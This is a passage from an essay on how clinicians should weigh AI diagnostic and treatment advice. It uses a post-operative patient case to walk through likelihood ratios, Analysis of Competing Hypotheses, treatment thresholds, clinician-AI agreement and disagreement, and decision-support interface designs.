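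But if the software computed the alert from his pulse, blood pressure and temperature, she already counted this evidence when she set her prior for sepsis at 50%. Suppose the probability of sepsis was 27% before anyone measured his vital signs, and those signs have the same likelihood ratio as the alert, 2.7. They raise the probability to 50%. If she then counts the alert separately, the probability rises to 73%, although nobody has learned anything new about him.

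The alert adds evidence of sepsis only if, among patients with these same vital signs, it appears more often in those who have sepsis. If the software used only the vital signs and always gives the same output for the same readings, the alert appears equally often in both groups, and its likelihood ratio is 1. The alert deserves more weight if the software used information the clinician lacked, such as overnight readings. The software may also weigh the vital signs better than she does. In that case its estimate should replace hers, since multiplying the two would count the same readings twice.

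The published specificity may not apply to this patient either. It is an average over everyone without sepsis, including many people who were only slightly ill. A man whose blood pressure has fallen because of a clot looks much more like a patient with sepsis than they do. If the alert appears for 60% of patients like him, its likelihood ratio for sepsis against embolism is only 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, even before she allows for double counting.

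For a similar reason, a language model's agreement is weak evidence when the model has read the same notes as the doctor. If such notes lead the model to suggest embolism for 90% of patients who have one and 80% of those who don't, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Réa-Neto and Vieira hold that agreement should raise a doctor's confidence only to the extent that the conclusion has survived separate scrutiny.

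Ordinary findings can overlap in this way too. The man's low blood pressure and raised lactate may both reflect poor circulation, in which case giving each its own row would count it twice. People don't seem to correct for this unprompted. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using a formal comparison table tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

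### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The formal table in that experiment was Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the best-known method of this kind, which Heuer developed at the CIA. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required structured techniques in intelligence work. Official American and British handbooks recommend ACH. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the method into eight steps.

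1. List the hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and assumptions for and against each one, including anything that should be there but is missing.
3. Draw the table and work across each row, judging how consistent the item is with every hypothesis.
4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and delete evidence that does not distinguish them.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
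6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few key items were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would suggest events are taking a different course.

Most of this applies easily to the man with the new hip. For the sixth step, the doctor might ask whether his calf was already swollen before the operation. If an old injury explains the swelling, she should delete the row for swelling, which lowers the probability of embolism from 91% to 60%. For the eighth, she might write that she would reconsider sepsis if bacteria grew in his blood cultures.

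The fifth step is the doubtful one. Heuer argued that anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with a favourite hypothesis, but that clear inconsistencies are rare and informative. Analysts now learn to score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of the problem. One hypothesis scores +2 on four items and −2 on a fifth. Another scores 0 on three items, +1 on one and −1 on the last. The method ranks the second hypothesis first, although hardly any evidence supports it.

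They suspect that the rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. Popper had universal claims in mind, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few diagnoses are universal claims of this kind. A normal calf would be inconsistent with an embolism in this sense but would not rule one out.

Small differences in scoring can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All the analysts give A a total of −5. The first scores each of the three items against B −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second scores two of them −2 and one −1, for a total of −5, and calls it a tie. The third scores each −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

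ACH also does not account for priors. A hypothetical disease that affects one in 1,000 patients like this man, and always produces both a swollen calf and a clear X-ray, would have no inconsistencies with the evidence. ACH would therefore rank it at least as high as embolism, although Bayes' rule gives it a probability of about 1%.

Heuer anticipated part of this criticism. He called the count of inconsistencies a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested that analysts could write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so an analyst who also added priors would have the table used for the hip case.

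### Tests of the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel ran the most informative test, reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to use ACH after half a day's training or to work without it. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The task is close to a diagnosis with perfect information, and the analysts' judgments can be checked against Bayes' rule. Assuming the characteristics were independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to one tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the next most likely.

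| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of how well each item distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

The last row covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose working was clear enough to check. Of the 25 analysts trained in ACH, only five followed its most distinctive rule, which is to rely on inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides instead, and they may have been right to do so given the flaws in the rule.

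Mandel and colleagues also asked the same analysts for probabilities. The four tribes were the only possibilities, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33 points. Analysts who used ACH were, however, much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But analysts who rated the evidence better were no more accurate about the tribes. The researchers speculate that working across the rows teaches people to judge evidence, while the scoring rule gives them a poor way to combine it.

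These results are weaker evidence about the table than about the whole method, because 16 of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table without being told to. Their instructions also asked them to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. In effect, the experiment tested a formal method against a short written prompt to compare explanations, and the formal method was no more accurate.

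Other experiments have also found little benefit. Karvetski and Mandel report that when Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario in 2019, it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In their own study, they gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a suspect's graffiti was the work of either a gang member or a street artist. As often happens in real investigations, the evidence came in vague terms such as "likely" and from informants of varying reliability. ACH did not make the participants' probabilities more coherent, and those who used it tended to score uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants failed to apply ACH properly. They also favoured questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used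 it, so the method had little bias to correct.

### What carries over to medicine

None of these experiments involved clinicians, and a comparison table might work better for them. Doctors can often look up how common a sign is in a disease, whereas analysts rarely have such figures. Doctors can also order another test, and they may later find out whether they were right, which gives them a chance to improve their estimates. The analysts in the tribe experiment averaged only about 14 months of experience, and with 25 in each group, a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

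Other differences make medicine harder. The analysts had all the relevant information, knew it was accurate and had a complete list of hypotheses. The captured man could belong to only one tribe, whereas a patient can have two diseases. If trained people chose the right answer only about a third of the time under those conditions, a doctor shouldn't assume that drawing a table will lead her to the right diagnosis.

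The difficulty of combining evidence probably carries over, because it is a problem of arithmetic and memory that has little to do with espionage. The tendency to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100% may carry over too. The analysts' probabilities added up to nearly 100% when they judged only whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, but to more than 100% when they judged the four tribes separately. A doctor who splits sepsis into chest, wound and bladder infections might likewise give it a higher total probability than if she had judged it as a single explanation.

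If she writes 60% for sepsis, 50% for embolism and 40% for cardiac failure, the total is 150%. She can correct this by dividing each figure by 1.5, which gives 40%, 33% and 27%. Mandel and colleagues found that a similar adjustment reduced the analysts' average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Some of this benefit came from noise cancelling out, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do for random numbers. A doctor could therefore ask two colleagues for their own estimates before telling them hers.

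This evidence supports using ACH's table but not its scoring rule. The table should have a row of priors at the top, and the scoring should count supporting evidence as well as contrary evidence.

### A quick question or a full calculation

On a busy ward, the comparison will usually be a spoken question or a line in the notes. Réa-Neto and Vieira suggest pausing to ask whether the diagnosis still explains the patient's course, whether any new evidence contradicts it and whether a dangerous alternative needs ruling out now. These questions take seconds to ask, but none is directly about finding evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. The doctor could also ask what they would expect to see with a clot that they wouldn't expect with sepsis.

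The verbal form goes wrong when a doctor skips this last question. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis looks for a fever, finds 37.9 °C and feels more certain, without asking how often patients with a clot have the same temperature. Naming both explanations in the question makes it harder to search only for confirmation.

Words also make a detailed story seem more probable than it is. Suppose a language model writes that the man's wound is infected, that the infection has spread to his lungs and that it has weakened his heart. The story explains all the findings, but all three parts have to be true. If 10% of patients like him have an infected wound, the infection reaches the lungs in 30% of those, and the heart weakens in 20% of those, the whole story has a prior probability of 0.6%. Embolism started at 30%, so the findings would have to be 50 times as probable under the story as under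 embolism for the two explanations to become equally probable. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. The numerical form guards against this because it records the prior and the fit separately.

Using numbers takes longer, and where no published figures exist for a patient like this one, the doctor has to guess. In a table, a guessed 40% looks as reliable as a measured one. She can also adjust her guesses, without quite meaning to, until they produce the answer she already believes. This is harder to do if she fills in the row before she sees the X-ray, because she does not yet know which numbers would support that answer.

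A numerical procedure doesn't guarantee a better answer either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that broke Bayes' rule into parts. Neither improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, and only ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Teaching people to think in counts may be more promising. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which intelligence analysts judged how probable each of two categories was and then chose between them. Before training, only 53% consistently chose the category they had called more probable. After brief training with diagrams that break a group of cases down into counts, as in the table of 1,000 patients, 83% did, although this shows greater consistency, not greater accuracy.

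The quick question is probably enough for most decisions, provided the doctor names two explanations and asks what would separate them. The full calculation is more useful when the findings support different explanations, when a rare disease seems to fit perfectly, or when she is unsure whether the alert adds any new information. As a middle option, she can write "much more common", "slightly more common" or "about the same" in each row instead of percentages. This still compares the likelihoods but doesn't suggest a precision she doesn't have. She still has to write down which explanation was more likely at the start, because the rows cover only the findings and, like ACH, leave out the priors.

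## Choosing an action after the comparison

The comparison put embolism at about 91% for the man with low blood pressure, sepsis at 6% and cardiac failure at 3%. Whether to treat each one, including the sepsis, also depends on how deadly the disease is and how dangerous its treatment is. A deadly disease can be worth treating even when it is unlikely, if the treatment is mild, and a dangerous treatment can be worth withholding even when the disease is nearly certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with lung cancer, which they want to be almost certain of before they start chemotherapy.

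### The treatment threshold

Evidence comes in degrees, but a doctor either gives a drug or does not. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold model as the link between the two. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it in the 1970s, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out how it works. Let *B* be how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated, and *H* how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated. If the probability of the disease is *p*, treating is better on average when

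*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

At the man's 6% probability of sepsis, antibiotics are justified if their benefit to a septic patient is more than about 16 times their harm to someone without sepsis. A ratio of 19 puts the treatment threshold at 1/20, or 5%, so antibiotics are justified, while a ratio of 9 puts it at 10%, so they are not.

The doctor is unlikely to know whether the true ratio is 9 or 19, and her 6% estimate for sepsis is also uncertain. If a leg infection explains the patient's swollen calf, for example, the probability of sepsis could be 17%, which is above both thresholds. Embolism would still be far more likely, but the higher probability of sepsis could reverse the decision about antibiotics, which is a reason to give them.

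The fluid bolus needs its own calculation because it could seriously harm a patient with a large clot or a failing heart. If its benefit in sepsis equals its harm in the other two conditions, the threshold for giving it is a 50% probability of sepsis. Even if the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%. She should withhold the bolus, although the software recommended it together with the antibiotics.

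*B* is a net benefit, so it accounts for side effects in patients who have the disease. The man's fresh wound could bleed on an anticoagulant whether or not he has a clot, and that risk lowers *B* as well as raising *H*. If *B* falls to zero, no probability of a clot is high enough to justify the drug.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and kidney disease. A scan has shown a small clot in a minor branch of a lung artery. The software recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, but her doctor prefers to monitor her without treatment. The doctor's diagnosis matches the software's, so comparing explanations for her breathlessness would not help the doctor decide whether to treat her.

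Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a second threshold for cases where the diagnosis is certain. The doctor should treat if the patient's risk of a bad outcome without treatment is higher than the treatment's risk of harm divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose an anticoagulant would give a patient a 4% risk of serious bleeding and reduce her risk of a new clot by 80%. If she considers a bleed and a new clot equally bad, she should take it if her risk of a new clot without it is above 5%. If she considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 10%. At a risk of 7%, the right decision would depend on how bad she considers a bleed compared with a clot.

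### Six possible actions

A doctor who has finished a comparison can do more than accept or reject the AI's recommendation.

| Action | When it makes sense | For the man with low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every treatment recommended passes its threshold | No, because the bolus fails |
| Accept in part | Some of the treatments pass and others fail | Give the antibiotics without the bolus |
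| Test first | A result could change the treatment, and waiting is safe | Ultrasound of the heart, then a scan of the lung arteries |
| Treat two causes at once | Each treatment passes, and neither makes the other condition much worse | Antibiotics and an anticoagulant |
| Override | The recommended treatment fails its threshold | Withhold the bolus |
| Call a colleague | The doctor lacks the expertise, or a mistake would be hard to reverse | Ask the surgeon how likely the wound is to bleed |

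Partial acceptance seems to be common. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating sepsis patients on paper with advice from a real AI model. Seven ignored the advice, two always followed at least part of it, and three followed either all of it or none of it. The other twelve "negotiated", for example by giving the recommended fluid but not the drug to raise blood pressure, or by delaying one of the two.

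Negotiating works well when the recommendation contains separate treatments, as it does here. Compromising on a dose is harder to defend. One litre of fluid is halfway between the software's two litres and the doctor's none, but none of the three explanations supports giving that amount. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the doctor might settle on a short course of anticoagulant, which they consider better informed than her original plan. That is true if the software has alerted her to a risk she had underestimated. Otherwise, she may be exposing the patient to a risk of bleeding only to reach a compromise.

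Treating two causes at once protects the patient if either explanation is right, but if he improves, the clinician will not know which drug helped. She can decide in advance which results, such as negative blood cultures, would lead her to stop the antibiotics.

### When waiting for a test costs more than it gains

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing to the model, which gives it two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between them, where its result could change what she does.

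Suppose a scan detects 95% of clots and clears 95% of patients without one, and an anticoagulant does twice as much good to a patient with a clot as harm to a patient without one. Of 100 patients like this man, 91 have a clot and 9 do not. If the doctor scans them all before treating, she spares about 9 patients a needless anticoagulant but leaves about 5 clots untreated. Each missed clot counts twice as much as each needless treatment avoided, so the gain and loss roughly cancel, and any harm from the wait makes scanning first the worse choice. If only 80 of the 100 had a clot, she would spare 19 and miss 4, and a short wait would be worthwhile.

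She can't reliably tell 91% from 80%. If the surgeon agrees, she could start the anticoagulant as a drip and stop it if the scan shows no clot. Delay is hardest to justify when a patient is getting worse too fast to wait for a result, or when every likely result would lead to the same treatment.

Some tests take only minutes. Eleven of the clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which briefly sends more blood to the heart. The AI had no access to this information. For this man, an ultrasound showing a strained right heart would support embolism and count against the bolus.

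### A good mechanism can support a harmful treatment

Even if the doctor has the right explanation, a treatment that follows from it by a convincing mechanism can do harm, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths.

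According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave one of three such drugs to 2,309 patients. The drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to continue with an active drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the placebo (3.0%). The excess included deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a second trial, which tested the third drug, moricizine, also ended early after excess cardiac deaths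 in the first two weeks of treatment.

A doctor who checked this reasoning at the bedside would have found nothing wrong, because her patient had the extra beats, they did signal danger, and they disappeared when he took the drug. Only a comparison with untreated patients could show that the drug was killing people. In the threshold model, *B* was negative, so a more certain diagnosis would not have helped. The doctor on the ward therefore has to ask both whether the man has sepsis and whether trials show that patients like him do better with the fluid bolus.

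Doctors also use treatments that work for unknown reasons. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews an argument based on such treatments, including paracetamol and the diabetes drug metformin. Critics reply that a doctor needs to know the reasons behind a recommendation to judge whether it applies to her patient. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare the patient with the people whose data the developers used to train and test the software. Trials that measured survival should therefore count for more than a persuasive mechanism, whether the mechanism supports the AI's advice or the doctor's objection to it.

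### When the doctor and the AI agree

If the software had also ranked embolism first, the doctor would probably have felt more confident. How much more confident she should be depends on how often she and the software make the same mistake.

*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives figures from a study in which 109 doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The doctors answered alone before seeing the AI's answer and explanation.

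| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 853 | 146 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 359 | 150 |

The doctors and the AI agreed 1,003 times, and both were wrong in 150 of those cases (15%). They tended to err on the same lesions, although Wies and colleagues call their answers independent because the doctors gave theirs before seeing the AI's. The doctors were wrong 51% of the time when the AI was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. The AI agreed with 85% of the doctors' right answers and 29% of their wrong ones, so agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, compared with about 4.1 if their errors had been unrelated.

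Agreement from the AI can also stop a doctor from looking further. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls it "false confirmation" when an AI confirms a doctor's mistake, and describes such errors as exceedingly difficult to detect. In the melanoma study, doctors kept their wrong answer in 131 of the 150 cases in which the AI gave the same one, about twice the 64 cases in which they gave up a right answer after the AI contradicted it.

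A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its answer. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested software that listened to a consultation and suggested diagnoses. When its suggestion was wrong, about 39% of doctors who could not see it ranked the same wrong diagnosis first, compared with 56% of those who could. The difference could be due to chance, but automation bias cannot explain the 39%. The conversation that misled the software also misled those doctors.

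Agreement between a clinician and an AI is better evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compares radiologists with an AI on 46 tumours. The radiologists got 8 wrong, nearly always by overestimating how far the tumour had spread, while the AI got 9 wrong in both directions. When they agreed, they were right in 33 of 35 cases (94%). The sample is small, but that is well above the accuracy either achieved alone.

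Agreement also counts for more when the doctor and the AI use different evidence. She learns little if a language model reads her notes and suggests embolism, but she learns something new about the patient if separate software reads only the ultrasound images and reports a strained right heart. She should also give agreement more weight if she recorded her view first and kept it from the model, and if the two chose the same diagnosis from many. The melanoma study allowed only two answers, so a doctor and an AI that were both wrong necessarily agreed.

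### When they disagree

Pozzi and colleagues describe several positions on what a clinician should do when an AI contradicts her. One is to defer to the AI if it is more accurate than she is. The melanoma study strongly supports this. The AI was right in 71% of the 505 cases where it and the doctors disagreed. The doctors reached 73% accuracy overall when they saw the AI's answers and decided for themselves when to follow them, but would have reached 80% if they had always followed them.

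The 15 best doctors are the exception. They were right in 26 of their 39 disagreements with the AI, and their accuracy fell from 87% to 81% after they saw its answers. Some of them may have been lucky, since the researchers identified the best doctors from their answers to the same cases. Even so, the party that is more accurate overall can be wrong in a particular disagreement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* makes the same point about classification software, which can be right more often than a doctor and still be wrong in some cases that she gets right. If nobody has entered the man's swollen calf in the record, the sepsis software's average accuracy is weak evidence of how it performs on patients whose records are missing such an important finding.

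Another position is that the clinician should be able to overrule the AI. The best argument for it is that one identifiable person can then decide quickly and answer for the decision. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules do not specify when overruling is right. They cite an accident at the Alton Towers theme park in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a ride's computerized safety system.

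Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose treating the AI as a second opinion. If it contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, their "rule of disagreement" requires her to consult another physician. Two doctors can question each other's reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. Hunton, The and Ilgen (*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, 2026) add that a colleague may raise an eyebrow or ask a follow-up question, whereas a language model rarely challenges the doctor's reasoning. But a colleague takes time to find and may suggest a third treatment. The rule also doesn't address false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a doctor who is wrong. Jongsma and Sand (*Agree to disagree*, 2022) argue that a doctor should have to justify agreeing with an AI as well as disagreeing.

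Clinicians disagree about how much weight an AI's recommendation deserves. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study, some likened AI to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or a less expert one.

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to use a disagreement as a prompt for inquiry. The doctor asks whether she and the AI have different evidence, weigh the same risks differently or are pursuing different goals for the patient. She may find that both are partly right or both are wrong. In this man's case, the inquiry is short because the software had no record of his calf. She can therefore explain why it favoured sepsis without assuming that either reasoned badly.

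This is the most useful of the positions, but it doesn't include a point at which to stop inquiring. Pozzi and colleagues think a standard protocol for all disagreements would be a mistake, because the causes vary too much. The treatment threshold can help determine when to stop, since further inquiry is pointless once no plausible answer would change the treatment. If the doctor finds nothing that explains the disagreement, and the software has a better record than she does with similar patients, she has good reason to defer to it.

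### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how 38 intensive-care physicians handled such conflicts. Each physician assessed six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

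The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes physicians who asked for senior help. Requests for help rose from 40% before the physicians saw any advice to 57% after they saw unsafe advice. The nurse then used a script to argue for one unsafe recommendation per physician, and persuaded two junior physicians to let it go ahead.

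The 83% is encouraging, but the physicians had no time pressure, had already committed to a dose, and knew that nobody had tested the tool on current patients. A moderately wrong dose would have been harder to spot. The 29% is not necessarily a drawback, because several doses can be reasonable and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest that most did not investigate the conflict. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart, the monitor or the patient. Skipping those checks may be sensible when the dose is absurd, but when the advice is plausible and wrong, a doctor would find the swollen calf by going back to the patient.

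### What to write down

Hunton and colleagues suggest that trainees justify their final decision independently of the AI's recommendation, and that supervisors ask, "If the AI's recommendation were wrong, how would you know?" A short note can cover both the justification and the answer. For the man with low blood pressure, it might read as follows.

- AI recommendation: probable sepsis, antibiotics and a two-litre bolus.
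- Decision: antibiotics and an anticoagulant, no bolus, scan of the lung arteries. Surgeon consulted about bleeding.
- Reasons: embolism most likely, given a swollen calf (not in the software's data) and a clear chest X-ray. Sepsis unlikely but dangerous to miss.
- What would change the plan: no clot on the scan, bacteria in the blood cultures, or bleeding from the wound.
- Next review: in one hour, or sooner if his blood pressure falls.

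The fourth entry matters most for the patient because it gives the night doctor specific reasons to abandon the plan. The doctor should write these reasons before the scan result arrives, so that they are the ones she had at the time.

Hospitals that require a note only when a doctor overrides the software make agreement the easier choice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who had to justify not taking a biopsy but would not have had to justify following the tool. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that imbalance. To save time, a hospital could require the full note only for treatments that are dangerous or hard to reverse and a single line for the rest.

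## Software that presents the alternatives to the clinician

So far the doctor has done most of the comparison herself, but designers of decision support have proposed software that does part of it. Their designs differ mainly in who chooses the alternatives and whether the software favors one. For the man with low blood pressure, they might work as follows (the screens are invented).

| Design | What the screen might show | What the doctor still has to do |
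|---|---|---|
| Evaluative AI | Sepsis, embolism and cardiac failure, with no favourite, and the evidence for and against whichever she selects | Choose what to examine and weigh the evidence |
| Contrastive explanation | Sepsis as the answer, with reasons for preferring it to embolism, which many doctors would suspect | Accept or reject the answer |
| Judicial protocol | An argument for sepsis beside an argument for embolism | Decide between them |
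| Multi-agent system | Which diagnosis stays first when the software changes his temperature, lactate or X-ray | Decide whether the changes were a fair test |

The AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues did something simpler when it summarized where it agreed and disagreed with the physician.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Evaluative AI is the closest of these to what the doctor did by hand. Miller illustrates it with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, which fall into seven categories. The software puts the likely diagnoses in bold, in this case melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage), but recommends none of them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itching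 and a recent change of colour). She can then select another diagnosis to see its evidence.

Miller expects this to reduce fixation, since there is no recommendation to fixate on. He also thinks it suits the way good doctors already work, and cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

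The bold type is still a kind of advice. If the software leaves the right diagnosis in plain type, the doctor can still select it but has less reason to. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options probably takes more effort than reading one answer. He recommends the design for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when the person responsible has time to explore. That might include deciding whether to give the man an anticoagulant, but not every alert on a busy ward.

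A version built on a language model would need a further safeguard. Lopez and colleagues found that if the doctor types in her hypothesis and asks for the evidence, the hypothesis can steer the model's answer. The software could avoid this by preparing the evidence for every option before she selects one.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 lay participants, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. A statistical model calculated each feature's weight of evidence, which is how strongly it counted for or against a price range. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about that answer. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and had to work out which price range it concerned. The third saw the evidence for and against all three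 ranges, but no answer. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Answer with evidence | Evidence without the answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose something else when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error in participants' probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
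| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing the evidence for every option made people much less likely to share the model's mistakes, and it took no longer. It also made them somewhat more likely to miss the model's right answers, so its value depends on how often the model is wrong. If everyone who stopped following a wrong answer had chosen the right price range instead, then by the formula given earlier for writing first, this design would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time. The threshold would be higher if some of them had chosen the other wrong range. A good diagnostic model may be wrong less often than that, but most sepsis alerts are false alarms, so this design suits them better.

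In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain their choices. Those who saw the evidence for every option used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when it supported two options about equally. But for one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant who saw that display chose medium, although the correct answer was high. Withholding a model's answer therefore does not protect users when the evidence they see comes from the same mistaken model.

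### Comparing the AI's answer with a likely human one

A contrastive explanation explains a recommendation by comparing it with what a person would probably have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built such a system for choosing exercises, described in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. One model recommends an exercise, and another, trained on the choices of people working without AI, predicts which exercise a person would pick. The software identifies how the two exercises differ, and a language model explains the difference in prose.

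One of their fictional clients is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggests pilates. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers suggest that in medicine, the alternative could be the treatment in an established guideline.

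The researchers tested the system with 628 lay participants, who chose among seven exercises for each client. The AI was right about 10 of the 14 clients. To measure what participants learned, the researchers also had them choose exercises for other clients without AI before and after this part.

| | Right during the main task | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
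| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrast with a predicted choice helped people learn more than an ordinary explanation did, which could matter in training. But the researchers measured learning only immediately afterwards, and more open-minded participants gained more than others. The contrast did not significantly change accuracy while people were using the AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

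The contrast did not help in those cases, probably because of how the researchers chose the alternative. Whenever the AI was wrong, the exercise it compared with its own answer was wrong too, and participants tended to take the better of two bad options. If software compared sepsis from a chest infection with sepsis from a wound infection, a doctor could likewise study the comparison closely and never consider a clot.

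Answering first did not reduce over-reliance either, although it had in earlier experiments. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why a participant's own answer was inferior was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit. Participants who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose.

Miller objects to contrastive explanations in general because they give only the evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. In the man's case, the sepsis software might explain that many doctors would suspect an embolism so soon after hip surgery, but that his temperature points to infection. That explanation would compare the right two diagnoses but omit the clear X-ray.

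### Opposing arguments

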